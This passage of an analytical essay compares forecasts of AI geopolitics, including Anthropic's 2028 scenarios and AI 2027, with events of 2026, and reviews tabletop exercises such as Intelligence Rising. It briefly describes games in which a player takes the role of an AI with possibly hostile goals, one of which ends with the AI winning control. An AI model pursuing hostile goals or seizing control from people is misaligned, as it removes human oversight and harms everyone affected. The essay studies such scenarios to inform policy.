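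Of its two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic prefers the one in which the United States tightens export controls, keeps its advantage in chips, and leaves democracies to set the rules for AI. Anthropic thinks this would also make safety talks with China more likely to succeed. The AI Futures Project instead wants an agreement first, because it expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and to be unwilling to give up any of it for safety. Even that small lead could give a tiny group sole control of superintelligence for some months, so its control might be decisive but brief.

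### What happens in tabletop exercises

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which people play the heads of governments and companies through an imagined crisis. Academics have developed it since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The people who run it wrote up findings from 43 games. Technology companies generally raced one another, espionage was common, and cooperation was hard. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so the games frequently ended without a single winner.

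*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The players learned that a move meant to protect a lead can threaten the chip supply that the lead depends on, though the moderator decided how large that threat was.

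The AI Futures Project held about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. One participant plays the AI, whose goals are drawn at random and may be obedient, hostile or mixed. A player in two of the project's games reported opposite results. In one, a competent American government led an international pause and people easily kept control. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, the other players behaved as expected, and the AI won easily. The player attributed this partly to China's weaker leverage. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest, as *AI 2040* does, that the outcome depends on Washington.

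Neither group appears to have published a count of how often control passed to a state, a company or the AI. Such a count would mostly reflect the rules of the game. For example, if a third of the possible draws gave the AI hostile goals, about a third of the games would start with a hostile AI. Participants also volunteer for a game about AI risk, and they don't stand to lose an election, a fortune or an army.

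Games are better at finding gaps in a plan. A team that decides to halt a training run must soon say who can order the halt and how it will know that the others have obeyed. If experienced officials keep making the same mistake in a game, that is a reason to practice the decision beforehand, but it doesn't show how often the mistake would happen outside the game.

### The forecasts and the events of 2026

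Two of the scenarios are old enough to compare with real events, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington becomes alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and starts a government project by 2028 | Voluntary reviews, an 18-day export restriction and an unenforceable accord; no merger |
| The leading company stays three to nine months ahead | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake one another within weeks |
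| The Pentagon quietly hires the leader in late 2026 | The Pentagon hired Anthropic in 2025 and blacklisted it in 2026 |
| China starts merging its companies' research in mid-2026 | State investors bought stakes and officials limited travel, but the companies remain separate |

Aschenbrenner was right that one frightening model could bring in the security agencies, as Mythos did, but he underestimated how much they could get without taking anything over. The president in *AI 2027* is more like the real one in refusing to nationalize the leading company and adding smaller controls instead. But *AI 2027* has the company and the government growing steadily closer, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court.

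Close rivals explain part of the difference, because officials who could buy from OpenAI had no need for a joint committee to run Anthropic. The government in OpenBrain's scenario has no equally good substitute. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is closer to 2026 because it has three American companies near the frontier. The White House puts military and intelligence staff in the security teams of all three. The companies comply and keep racing, because any one that slowed down would lose to the others. In reality, Anthropic postponed a training run by only a few weeks in November, while its rivals were close.

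Research speed has kept up with the *AI 2027* timetable better than government control has. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to make algorithms improve four times as fast by March 2027, roughly doubling the overall pace of progress. In the autumn of 2026, METR already estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast. The comparison is rough, because METR measured the speedup against an earlier period when AI was already helping somewhat. If the estimate is right, research is several months ahead of the scenario. Washington, however, has no equivalent of the Oversight Committee that OpenBrain gets in the scenario in October 2027.
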